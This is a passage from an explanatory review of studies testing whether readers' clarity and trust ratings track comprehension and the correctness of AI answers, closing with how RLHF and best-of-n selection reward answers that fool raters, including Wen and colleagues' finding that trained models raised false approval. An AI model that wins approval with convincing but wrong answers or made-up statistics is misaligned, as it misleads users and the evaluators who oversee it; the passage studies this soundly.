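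The test has weaknesses, however. The human summaries were the shortest, and people could look back at the text while answering the multiple-choice questions, so the answers may have been quicker to find. Another language model, Llama 3, wrote the questions, and the paper doesn't specify which text it based them on. If it used the human summary, the questions may have echoed that summary's wording or asked about points that GPT-4 left out. Each worker could also respond to up to 20 summaries, but the statistical tests comparing the versions didn't account for this. The study is a good reason not to treat clarity ratings as a measure of understanding, but it is weaker evidence that people explain research better than AI does, especially since GPT-4 is now an old model.

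### How ratings can predict scores but fail to rank systems

The ratings did contain some information about comprehension. Guo and colleagues used each rating separately to predict the share of multiple-choice questions a worker got right, allowing for differences between workers and between abstracts. For this analysis they used a stricter set of 459 annotations, keeping only those with a correct answer to an attention question and a completion time in the middle half of the range.

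All five ratings weakly predicted scores. When a rating was one standard deviation higher, the score was higher by between 3.7 percentage points, for simplicity, and 4.8, for faithfulness. The increase for simplicity (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 7.1 points) is about one extra correct answer for every nine readers.

Even this may overstate what an ordinary clarity survey would find. The workers rated simplicity after answering the questions, so those who had struggled could take that into account. In most surveys, raters have no such feedback.

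A rating can help distinguish readers who understood more from those who understood less and still not show which system people understand better. In the invented results below for two systems, half of each system's readers rate its summaries 5 and half rate them 3.

| System | Mean score of readers who gave a 5 | Mean score of readers who gave a 3 | Mean rating | Mean score overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
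| **A** | 2.2 out of 3 | 2.0 out of 3 | 4.0 | 2.1 out of 3 |
| **B** | 1.8 out of 3 | 1.6 out of 3 | 4.0 | 1.7 out of 3 |

Within each system, readers scored 0.1 questions higher for each standard deviation increase in their ratings, which is about as strong a link as Guo and colleagues found. But the two systems have the same average rating, so comparing ratings doesn't reveal the 0.4-question difference between their readers' scores. With a link this weak, ratings would predict that difference only if A's average were four points higher than B's, which is the full range of a five-point scale.

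Careful readers may understand more of a text and also find it easier, whoever wrote it, which would link clarity ratings to comprehension scores within each system. But readers who see only one version of a summary can't compare it with another, and they can't notice that it leaves out a point they never knew about.

### Self-declared experts

The workers also said whether they had never encountered a summary's topic, were somewhat familiar with it or were experts. One of the paper's charts shows how many of the three questions each group got right.

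| Familiarity | Annotations | None right | One right | Two right | Three right | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never encountered** | 586 | 13% | 34% | 36% | 17% | 1.56 |
| **Somewhat familiar** | 617 | 12% | 24% | 30% | 34% | 1.88 |
| **Expert** | 134 | 51% | 30% | 13% | 6% | 0.73 |

Self-declared experts did far worse than people who had never encountered the topic. They got no questions right in 51% of cases and at least two right in 19% according to these counts, though the paper's text gives 21% for the latter. If each question had four options, guessing would produce an average of 0.75 correct answers, almost exactly what the self-declared experts scored.

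Guo and colleagues suggest overconfidence as an explanation. But they excluded anyone with medical training or graduate-level biology courses, so probably few of the workers were real experts. The figures also come from the full data, which include the inattentive workers whom the stricter set was meant to remove. People clicking through without reading may choose "expert" as readily as any other option. Since each worker could respond to 20 summaries, as few as seven people could have produced all 134 annotations. The result is a reason to be cautious about self-declared expertise in online panels, but it is weak evidence of how well real experts understand plain-language summaries.

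### When ratings and performance agree

Ratings and test results can also agree. For *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Patients Reading Clinical Notes*, Mannhardt, Bondi-Kelly and colleagues (2024) had 200 people, nearly all women over 40, each read three doctors' notes about breast cancer care, with different amounts of help from GPT-4. After each note, participants answered four multiple-choice questions about what the patient had to do next, then rated their comprehension from 0 to 3.

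With the most help, which included a simplified version and definitions of medical terms, readers' self-rated comprehension rose from 1.45 to 2.25. The share of questions they answered correctly rose from 53.7% to 60.5%, or about one extra correct answer for every four notes. The higher ratings reflected a real improvement, but someone who saw only the ratings would probably have expected a bigger one.

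The agreement was closer in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In one of its studies, 80 people each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 suggested an answer to each, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of the ten suggestions were right. One group of 20 saw only the suggestion. Three other groups saw the suggestion with either ChatGPT's explanation, a human expert's explanation, or the probability that ChatGPT gave each option. These three groups rated the help they received from 1 to 5.

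| Help shown with the suggestion | Clarity | Understanding | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT's explanation** | 4.40 | 4.40 | 72.5% |
| **Expert's explanation** | 3.70 | 3.85 | 55.5% |
| **Probabilities** | 3.74 | 3.26 | 47.0% |

ChatGPT's explanations had the highest ratings and led to the best performance. Only the group that saw them scored above 60%, which is what people would have scored by accepting every suggestion, so this group must have done more than copy. The explanations rated second for understanding also led to the second-best performance. A different set ranked second for clarity, but a gap of 0.04 points means nothing with 20 people per group.

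The task may explain the agreement. An LSAT question is an argument in words, so a reader can immediately apply a written explanation to it. The difference in performance was also large enough for even a rough measure to detect. Answering correctly is only an indirect test of understanding the explanation, because a person can choose the right option for the wrong reason.

Cohen and colleagues found less agreement between clarity ratings and accuracy on visual puzzles, in which people had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. People gave probabilities an average clarity rating of 4.42, compared with 3.50 for a language model's explanations and 3.43 for heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. Accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 60.5% among the groups that had help from AI and didn't differ significantly between them. The group that saw probabilities was the most accurate,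 so a larger study might have supported the ratings too.

In a separate experiment with 27 people and similar puzzles, explanations raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. Confidence isn't the same as clarity, but here too the explanations made people more confident in their answers without making the answers more accurate.

### Matching self-ratings to test questions

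A general rating such as "I understood the text" may fail to show whether a reader understood because it covers too much. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, used more specific ratings. In their study, 61 people with no formal background in AI used one of two interactive websites, PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, to learn how language models produce text. Afterwards, the participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions covering nine learning objectives, then rated a statement beginning "I could explain" for each objective.

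One objective was to distinguish between a model being confident and being correct. A question on this objective asked about a model that writes that it is 99% sure the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. The right answer was that the model generated the "99%" in the same way as the rest of the sentence.

The PatchLens group rated itself higher than the Transformer Explainer group, averaging 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30, but answered fewer questions correctly, 57% compared with 67%. The ratings and test scores may therefore favour different tools, but neither difference is firmly established. The Transformer Explainer group scored 1.22 questions higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 questions lower to 2.78 higher.

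Participants with higher average self-ratings did tend to have higher total scores, with a correlation of 0.44 in the PatchLens group and 0.52 in the other. Part of this may be because people rated themselves just after the test. It may also reflect what they already knew, which was not tested before they used the tools.

It is less clear whether people knew which objectives they had understood. Within each person, the link between ratings and correct answers was slightly positive in one group and slightly negative in the other, and both estimates were compatible with no link. Fifteen of the 61 participants gave the same rating to all nine objectives. Asking people to rate each objective separately therefore doesn't guarantee that their ratings will distinguish between objectives, and a researcher who wants to know which parts of an answer people missed has to test people on each part.

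### Writing a comprehension test

A good comprehension test needs questions that require different kinds of understanding. Suppose a chatbot's answer explains that a bowel cancer screening test checks for blood in the stool, that some tumours bleed only occasionally, and that people with a positive result should have a colonoscopy to find the cause.

| Type of question | Example | What a good reply contains |
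|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | "What does the test look for?" | Blood in the stool |
| **Inference** | "Can someone with cancer get a negative result? Why?" | Yes, because the tumour may not have been bleeding when the person took the sample |
| **Application** | "Ana's test is positive, but she feels well and wants to wait a year and repeat it. What should she do instead?" | Have a colonoscopy now, because feeling well doesn't explain the blood |

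Recall questions are the easiest to write, but readers can answer them by repeating words they don't understand. Inference questions require readers to combine points that the text doesn't connect, and application questions ask them to use the content in a new case. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a type of application question called forward simulation. People saw an explanation of how a model classified irises, then predicted which species the model would choose for a particular flower.

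Researchers should base the questions on a list of points that readers need to take away, ideally agreed before anyone sees the competing answers. Otherwise, the test may favour one version's wording. In the *PatchLens* study, three of the four options for one question, including the right one, mentioned the model's "weights", a term taught in Transformer Explainer but not in the PatchLens tutorial. Without that question, the difference between the groups fell from 1.22 questions to 0.91. If an answer leaves out an essential point, that is a real fault, so researchers should keep the question about it and report the omission.

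Researchers also need to ask enough questions. Guo and colleagues asked three, which allows only four possible scores. Lincroft and colleagues estimated that even on a 13-question test, one person's score was typically off by about 1.5 questions. Testing more people makes a group's average more precise, but covering more of the content requires more questions.

A comprehension test measures different things depending on whether readers can still see the text. If they can, they may find the right sentence without understanding it, and if they can't, they also have to remember it. Hiding the text makes sense for recall and inference questions, preferably with a short unrelated task before the questions so that readers can't just repeat the last sentence. For application questions, researchers can leave the text visible if people would normally have it in front of them, as with a leaflet or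 a saved chat. They should do the same for every version of the text and report whether readers could see it.

Scoring written replies requires a marking guide that lists the ideas a good reply contains. Guo and colleagues instead scored readers' recall by how many words their replies shared with the summary. That method penalises people for putting the content in their own words, even though doing so is often a sign that they understood it.

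A test also needs a no-reading baseline, which is the score of similar people who answer the questions without seeing the text. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Lincroft and colleagues included such a group. Suppose readers of answer A get 80% of the questions right, readers of answer B get 70%, and people who read neither get 60%. Reading A added 20 percentage points and reading B added 10, so readers learned twice as much from A, although the raw scores look similar. Without the baseline, a researcher might claim that readers learned 80% of the content from A, when most of that score came from guessing and prior knowledge.

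The baseline can also be used in a pilot to find test questions that need replacing before the main study. If nearly everyone answers a question correctly without reading the text, that question can't measure what the text taught. As with the persuasion item in the model questionnaire, the baseline should come from a separate, randomly assigned group rather than from testing readers beforehand. Readers should still rate clarity right after reading the answer, before taking the test.

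## Whether answers that read clearly are correct

A reader can pass a comprehension test on an answer and still come away with a false belief, because the answer may be wrong. Clarity ratings can help identify correct answers only if wrong answers tend to read less clearly, or if readers notice errors and lower their ratings. Whether readers notice errors depends on the answer's checkability, meaning how accurately and quickly they can tell whether it is right.

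### What readers use when they can't check

People who know a subject can check an answer against what they already know. Everyone else would have to look things up, which takes more time than most surveys allow, so they judge the answer by how smoothly it reads, how confident it sounds, how long it is and how well organised it seems.

People who know a subject usually explain it better than people who don't, so clear writing has long been a reasonable sign of knowledge. But the sign is useful only if right and wrong answers differ in clarity. Suppose half of a set of answers are right. If 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones read clearly, a clear answer has a 64% chance of being right. If a language model writes nearly everything well, so that 95% of the right answers and 93% of the wrong ones read clearly, the chance is only 51%.

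### Processing fluency and truth

People tend to take processing fluency, or ease of reading, as a sign of truth. Early evidence came from repetition, which makes a statement easier to take in. In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible but obscure statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. When a statement was repeated, students rated it as more likely to be true, even if it was false. Their ratings did not rise for statements that were new in each session.

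Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found a similar effect without repetition in their 1999 paper *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, but not the hard-to-read ones.

In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made people more likely to believe statements that contradicted facts they knew. But Christian Unkelbach showed in 2007 that people can learn to distrust fluency. After practising with statements that were usually false when easy to read, they became more likely to judge easy-to-read statements false. Chatbot users rarely get such practice, because they seldom find out which fluent answers were wrong.

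All these experiments used single sentences. A chatbot's answer gives readers much more to judge by, so the effect of fluency could be larger or smaller.

### The easiness effect

Simple science texts make lay readers more confident in their own judgment, which psychologists call the easiness effect. Lisa Scharrer and colleagues described it in *The Seduction of Easiness* (2012) and tested it on real articles in *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017). In the later study, after reading science articles written for the public, laypeople agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgments than after reading articles written for experts.

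Agreeing with a popular article isn't a mistake if its claims are true, and popular articles may also leave out doubts that experts include. Readers' confidence is more worrying, because those who feel able to judge a medical claim themselves have less reason to ask a doctor. Rewriting a chatbot's answer in plainer words could therefore raise its clarity rating and make readers less likely to check it.

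### Lay ratings of accurate and inaccurate medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked laypeople to rate answers whose accuracy physicians had already judged. The AI answers came from GPT-3, which was already an old model when the final version of the study appeared in 2025, so the proportion of bad answers is a poor guide to current chatbots. Readers' ability to tell good answers from bad ones probably depends less on the model's age, since there is no obvious reason why a more fluent model's errors would be easier to spot.

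The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer people's health questions, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether all the information in each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes" (3 points), "maybe" (2) or "no" (1). Answers with at least 10 of 12 points counted as accurate, and 56% met this threshold.

"Inaccurate" is a rough label. A "maybe" vote meant the information was debatable or depended heavily on the situation, so an answer with three "maybe" votes and one "yes" counted as inaccurate even though no physician found a false statement in it. An answer with three "yes" votes and one "no" had enough points to count as accurate, although the paper's written definition excludes any answer with a "no".

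For the lay experiments, the researchers selected 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 doctors' answers, each to a different question. Each participant saw ten question-and-answer pairs. In the first experiment, 98 people rated how well they understood each answer and guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written it. They guessed correctly about half the time, as expected by chance, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

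In the second experiment, 96 people again rated how well they understood the answer. They also judged whether it was valid, rated how trustworthy and complete it was, and imagined what they would do if their own doctor had given it.

| Lay readers' judgment | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Understood the answer (first experiment)** | 4.53 | 4.56 | 4.32 |
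| **Understood the answer (second experiment)** | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| **Called it valid** | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| **Found it trustworthy** | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| **Found it complete and satisfactory** | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| **Would follow the advice** | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants reported understanding the AI's answers significantly better than the doctors', whether or not the AI's answers were accurate. The accurate and inaccurate AI answers didn't differ significantly on any of these measures. If participants took "valid" to mean "right" and every answer labelled inaccurate was wrong, the false approval rate was 87%.

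The abstract of the 2025 version, MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, says that participants were very willing to follow potentially harmful advice. Their average rating of 3.85 only partly supports this, because they were imagining someone else's problem and some of the answers labelled inaccurate may have been harmless.

Word counts and scores on a standard readability formula didn't differ significantly between the three groups of answers, so they don't explain why people found the doctors' answers harder to follow. Typing errors may be part of the reason. One doctor's reply about taping an athlete's hands contained several misspellings, while GPT-3's answer to the same question was tidy.

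Another pair of answers shows how a clear answer could mislead a reader. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 wrote one simple sentence saying that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A reader who knows nothing about lungs has little reason to find GPT-3's answer less clear than the doctor's.

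### How often the rating would pick the accurate answer

The published averages make it possible to estimate how useful a clarity rating would be for choosing between an accurate and an inaccurate AI answer. The first step is to divide the difference between the average ratings by their typical spread:

standardised difference = (accurate mean − inaccurate mean) ÷ √((accurate SD² + inaccurate SD²) ÷ 2)

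In the first experiment, the standard deviations were 0.69 for accurate answers and 0.62 for inaccurate ones, so the standardised difference is −0.03 ÷ 0.66, or about −0.05. In the second, they were 0.73 and 0.87, which gives 0.10 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.12. If ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that a randomly chosen accurate answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inaccurate one is:

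chance = Φ(standardised difference ÷ √2)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The chance is about 49% in the first experiment and 54% in the second, so choosing between the answers by clarity would work about as well as tossing a coin.

This calculation is approximate. Five-point ratings bunched near the top don't follow a bell curve, and many pairs would tie, in which case the formula in effect breaks the tie at random. The calculation also treats the ratings as independent, although each person rated ten answers. It compares answers to different questions, so the accurate ones may have covered harder topics. A study of accurate and inaccurate answers to the same questions could find a larger difference.

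The estimate is also for one rating of each answer, and averaging several readers' ratings would reduce the noise. About ten people rated each answer in the study. If all the spread in ratings came from differences between readers, the accurate answer would have the higher average of ten ratings about 61% of the time in the second experiment, but only 46% of the time in the first, where inaccurate answers were rated higher overall. Real answers differ in clarity for reasons unrelated to accuracy, so both figures would be closer to 50% in practice.

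By the same formula, clarity ratings were better at separating AI answers from doctors' answers. An inaccurate AI answer would be rated clearer than a doctor's answer about 59% of the time in the first experiment and 63% in the second. The four physicians labeled the accuracy of only the AI's answers, so these figures don't show how often an inaccurate AI answer would be rated clearer than a correct answer.

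### How labels affect trust

In Shekar and colleagues' third experiment, 100 people first read that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The label was assigned at random and was often false. Accurate AI answers had an average trustworthiness rating of 4.55 with the doctor label and 4.10 with either other label. Doctors' answers averaged 4.15 with the doctor label, 3.87 with the AI label and 3.75 with the label for a doctor assisted by AI.

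The doctor label had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found inaccurate AI answers. The researchers suggest that trust rises only when an answer is both accurate and labeled as a doctor's. But the paper doesn't directly compare the label's effects on accurate and inaccurate answers, so the two effects may not really differ. Ratings of understanding were also somewhat higher with the doctor label for accurate AI answers and doctors' answers, though not significantly.

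Labels may have influenced physicians too. Three of the four physicians who judged the AI's answers also rated the doctors' answers, knowing which were which, and gave the AI significantly lower scores for accuracy and completeness. Six other physicians rated the same answers without knowing their source and found no significant difference. The two panels had different members, so the labels may not fully explain the different results.

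This is a problem for the main result because the physicians who provided the answer key also knew they were judging AI. If that made them too strict, some answers they called inaccurate were correct, and lay readers were right to rate them highly. Anyone building an answer key should hide the source from the experts as well as from the raters.

### Advice on technology-facilitated abuse

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* reports similar results with newer models and raters who have personal experience. In the study, 114 people whose partners had used technology to control or harass them each rated five answers. They gave each answer two scores from 0 to 3, one for how confident they would be in following the advice and one for how difficult it would be to follow. The 180 answers came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, and two chatbots for abuse survivors,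 Ruth and Aimee.

Experts found that the models often gave wrong or incomplete advice. All four made two mistakes that don't make advice harder to follow. They sometimes recommended virtual private networks, which hide a user's internet address, for problems these networks don't solve, such as spyware already on a phone. They also listed static on calls or odd text messages as signs of spyware, though the experts hadn't found these signs reliable in their work with survivors.

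Survivors' ratings didn't differ significantly between the answers that experts considered perfect and the rest, but this doesn't prove that the ratings were equal. Experts considered only 22 answers perfect, and each answer had three or four survivor ratings, which agreed poorly with one another. The researchers also compared perfect and imperfect answers from specific models, which made the groups even smaller. Aimee had two perfect answers, with about six ratings in total. Given how much confidence ratings varied, a comparison with Aimee's other answers would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.9 points on the three-point scale.

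Of the four models, survivors were most confident about following Aimee's advice, with an average of 2.35, and found it the easiest to follow. But experts judged 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, the highest share of the four, so an organisation that chose a chatbot by the survivors' ratings would have picked the one that did worst on safety. GPT-4o had the lowest share, at 54%. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the experts checked fewer of Aimee's answers than of GPT-4o's.

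Complete advice may also be harder to follow. Including every necessary warning makes an answer longer, and participants described answers as overwhelming 71 times. A correct answer could therefore get a lower rating than a shorter one that leaves out a danger.

### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. They instructed several language models to answer cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language, and collected 1,500 answers. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers then checked 300 answers more carefully themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

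| Style | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | Smallest share of errors that crowdworkers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| **No instruction** | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| **Assertive** | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |
| **Simple language** | 5.1% | 25.0% | 80% |
| **Complex language** | 4.4% | 18.6% | 76% |

The last column follows from the other two, assuming crowdworkers flagged errors at the same rate in the answers the researchers checked. If every error they flagged was real, they caught 9% of the errors in assertive answers (2.2 out of 24.6) and missed 91%. If some flags were false alarms, they missed more.

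Crowdworkers found fewer errors in the assertive answers than in any of the other four styles. But the researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, and by their count the assertive style was among the least accurate. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the true error rates are uncertain. They also knew what they were testing for, and they acknowledge that their judgments weren't strictly unbiased.

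These raters could have checked the facts, and their instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google. Judging by their pay, however, they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair of answers, which they had to check for seven kinds of error. People can therefore rely on tone because they lack time or motivation, as well as because they lack knowledge.

The raters also struggled to judge accuracy separately from other qualities. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. Raters rightly marked these answers as less relevant, but also as less factual, even though an irrelevant answer can still be accurate.

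Simple language didn't make raters trust answers more in this study, and they rated complex answers slightly higher in quality than simple ones. Difficult wording can suggest expertise, so a reader might rate a technical answer as less clear but trust it more.

Confident wording would be a useful sign that an answer is correct if models used it only when their answers were likely to be correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested explanations from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, two older models, with different expressions of certainty. People were least confident in an answer when the explanation included "I am not sure", more confident when it included "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it expressed high confidence.

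*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) compared how assertively GPT-4 explained its verdicts on political claims with its internal certainty about them. Internal certainty here is an estimate of the probability the model assigned to its answer being right. Assertiveness and internal certainty were only weakly related, and GPT-4 often wrote assertively when its certainty was low. Newer models may do better, but readers can't see a model's internal certainty, so they can't tell when an assertive tone is justified.

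### Length and explanations

In the experiments with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, longer explanations also made people more confident in the answer but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Length can easily raise ratings in a clarity survey in the same way, since a longer answer may seem more thorough without giving readers a better way to check it.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied explanations of answers that people couldn't easily check. They showed high school graduates difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct verdict.

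Each of the five groups had about 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others saw one of four kinds of explanation. A reasoning trace is the text that a model generates while working towards its answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Said the explanation helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| **Arguments for the answer** | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
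| **Arguments for and against** | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| **Summary of the reasoning trace** | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| **Full reasoning trace** | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |

The paper uses "misjudgment" for the false approval rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people accepted. It uses "false trust" for the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation, and was 43.9% when they saw arguments for the answer.

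Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. People in every group accepted about half of the wrong answers, so none of the explanations made them good at catching errors. However, the share of right answers they accepted exceeded the share of wrong ones by 6 percentage points with no explanation, 16 with arguments for the answer and 21 with the full trace. The explanations seem to have helped people somewhat, mainly by making them more willing to accept right answers.

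The group shown arguments for and against had the lowest false approval rate, 7 points below the group shown no explanation. That is promising, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

The last column is the closest to a clarity rating, because people rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. In the group with full traces, people accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. Yet the paper's percentages imply that 55% of the answers with helpful traces were right, compared with 44% of the others. People relied heavily on their sense of understanding to judge correctness, though it was at best a weak sign of it. Some may also have called a trace helpful after deciding that the answer was right.

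*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that explanations help people check factual claims, except when the explanations are convincing but wrong. When people given explanations or retrieved sources judged a claim wrongly, their confidence still averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Time spent on the task was only weakly correlated with accuracy (about 0.10), so asking raters to take their time may not be enough.

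### Feeling that one understands

The sense of understanding is also closely linked to trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts of how a predictive model had reached its results. Everyone saw each chart both with and without a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, and rated their understanding of the model and their trust in its prediction from 1 to 5.

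With explanations, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The researchers compared the two changes within each person and found that trust rose by about 0.68 points for each point that perceived understanding rose. The average rise of 0.35 points in perceived understanding therefore accounts for about 0.24 points (0.35 × 0.68) of the roughly 0.26-point rise in trust. A person whose perceived understanding hadn't changed would have gained only about 0.02 points of trust.

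This calculation, called a mediation analysis, fits the idea that explanations raise trust by making people feel that they understand. But the researchers changed only the explanations, not people's understanding directly, so trust could have come before the feeling of understanding, or a halo effect could have raised both ratings, as in *XplainLLM*.

The explanations didn't only help people read the charts, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also instructed to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. For a chart about faulty circuit boards, it added that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That gives even someone who can't read the chart a reason to trust the system, and this chart had the largest increase in perceived understanding.

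Nobody tested whether people understood the charts any better or could spot a faulty prediction. Truss and colleagues recognise that the explanations may have helped people understand or only given them an illusion of understanding. The explanation of the circuit-board chart is about 200 words long, yet people spent only about 5% longer on pages with explanations, a difference that wasn't significant. Perhaps the explanations saved them time puzzling over the charts, or many people skimmed the text and still felt they understood more.

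### When clarity ratings do track accuracy

Ratings can rise with accuracy when readers can check the content. In *XplainLLM*, explanations scored higher for understandability when the model had answered a common-sense question correctly, and most adults can answer such questions themselves. In Cohen and colleagues' study, the clearest explanations of law-school logic questions also led to the most correct answers, and readers could see the whole argument.

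Before seeing the AI's answer, participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment said whether they already knew the solution, and those who did wrote it down. When given no explanation, people who said they knew the solution judged the AI's answer correctly 80% of the time. Those who thought they might solve the problem with more time, and those who couldn't solve it, were right about 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The 33-point gap is hard to dismiss, though some of the groups that knew the solution may have made as few as 13 judgments.

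To judge whether an answer is correct, readers need knowledge that covers that particular answer. Even working programmers miss errors in ChatGPT's answers about code. The knowledge can also come from experience rather than training. In the study of technology-facilitated abuse, survivors knew how their partners might react, and they raised the concern 72 times in their comments that following the advice might make an abuser more dangerous. Experts often criticised the models for leaving out this warning. The survivors' ratings, however, didn't clearly separate good answers from bad.

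In Shekar and colleagues' second experiment, lay readers rated accurate answers slightly higher than inaccurate ones on understanding, validity, trust and completeness. None of the differences was significant, and the four measures aren't independent, but a larger study might find that lay ratings contain a little information about accuracy. The standardised difference was about 0.2 for trustworthiness and 0.12 for understanding, so ratings of trust may reflect accuracy better than ratings of clarity do.

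Clarity is a poor substitute for correctness even when the two go together. If raters can lower a clarity score because they noticed an error, they can also report the error, which is more useful to the researcher. Those who can't notice errors can judge an answer only by how it reads.

Researchers can measure how closely clarity and accuracy are linked in their own set of answers. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) has a suitable design. Three language models each answered 30 medical questions from an online forum. Five physicians rated the 90 answers for accuracy and ten laypeople rated them for ease of understanding, without knowing which model had written each one. Researchers can then check whether the clearest of the three answers to each question is also the most accurate. Comparing answers to the same question avoids the main weakness of Shekar and colleagues' study, in which accurate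 and inaccurate answers covered different topics.

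## Training and selecting models on human approval

Raters who accept some wrong answers do limited harm in a survey. The harm grows when developers use the same judgments to choose or train a model, because they then reward any answer that raters accept, even if it is wrong.

### How optimisation magnifies raters' mistakes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used way to train chatbots. People score or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the chatbot over many rounds of trial and error so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. They use the reward model because having people judge every attempt would cost too much. But the reward model also learns the raters' mistakes, so the chatbot can score as well by exploiting those mistakes as by answering correctly.

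An invented example shows how the problem grows. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 38% are obviously wrong, and 2% are wrong but backed by made-up statistics. Raters approve 80% of the right answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and 90% of the ones with made-up statistics. A developer generates *n* answers to each question and keeps the one of the type that raters approve most often. Any answer with made-up statistics will win, so the developer keeps a right answer only if there is at least one right answer and none with made-up statistics:

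share right = 0.98ⁿ − 0.38ⁿ

| Answers generated per question | Kept answers that raters approve | Kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 54% | 60% |
| **4** | 79% | 90% |
| **16** | 83% | 72% |
| **100** | 89% | 13% |

Light selection for human approval improves accuracy because it removes the obviously wrong answers. With more selection, approval keeps rising while accuracy falls sharply, and a developer who tracks only approval will think the model is still improving. Training on approval can have the same effect, since the model learns to write more of the kinds of answers people approve of. Trying dozens of prompts and keeping the one with the highest clarity rating can also have this effect.

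### Training a model to win approval

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real evaluators. They distinguish three rewards:

- The oracle reward is true correctness, judged against the answer key.
- The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time.
- The training reward is a cheap automatic substitute for that person's verdict.

Developers want correct answers but can often train only on a substitute for correctness, such as human approval. If the substitute and the evaluators share a weakness, a model that learns to exploit it will also fool the evaluators.

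The researchers trained two small models that are now old, Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long passages and Deepseek-Coder-7B to write programs. For the passages, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two models' answers. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot had usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

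This reward was a good substitute for human judgment by the usual standard, agreement with evaluators. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different evaluators (0.63). True correctness correlated less with the verdicts (0.49). A reward can therefore match human judgment closely by repeating evaluators' mistakes.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the passage answers and had three minutes for each. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. For each task, evaluators judged the answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them.

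| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passages, judgments of similar arguments** | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| **Passages, Chatbot Arena preferences** | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
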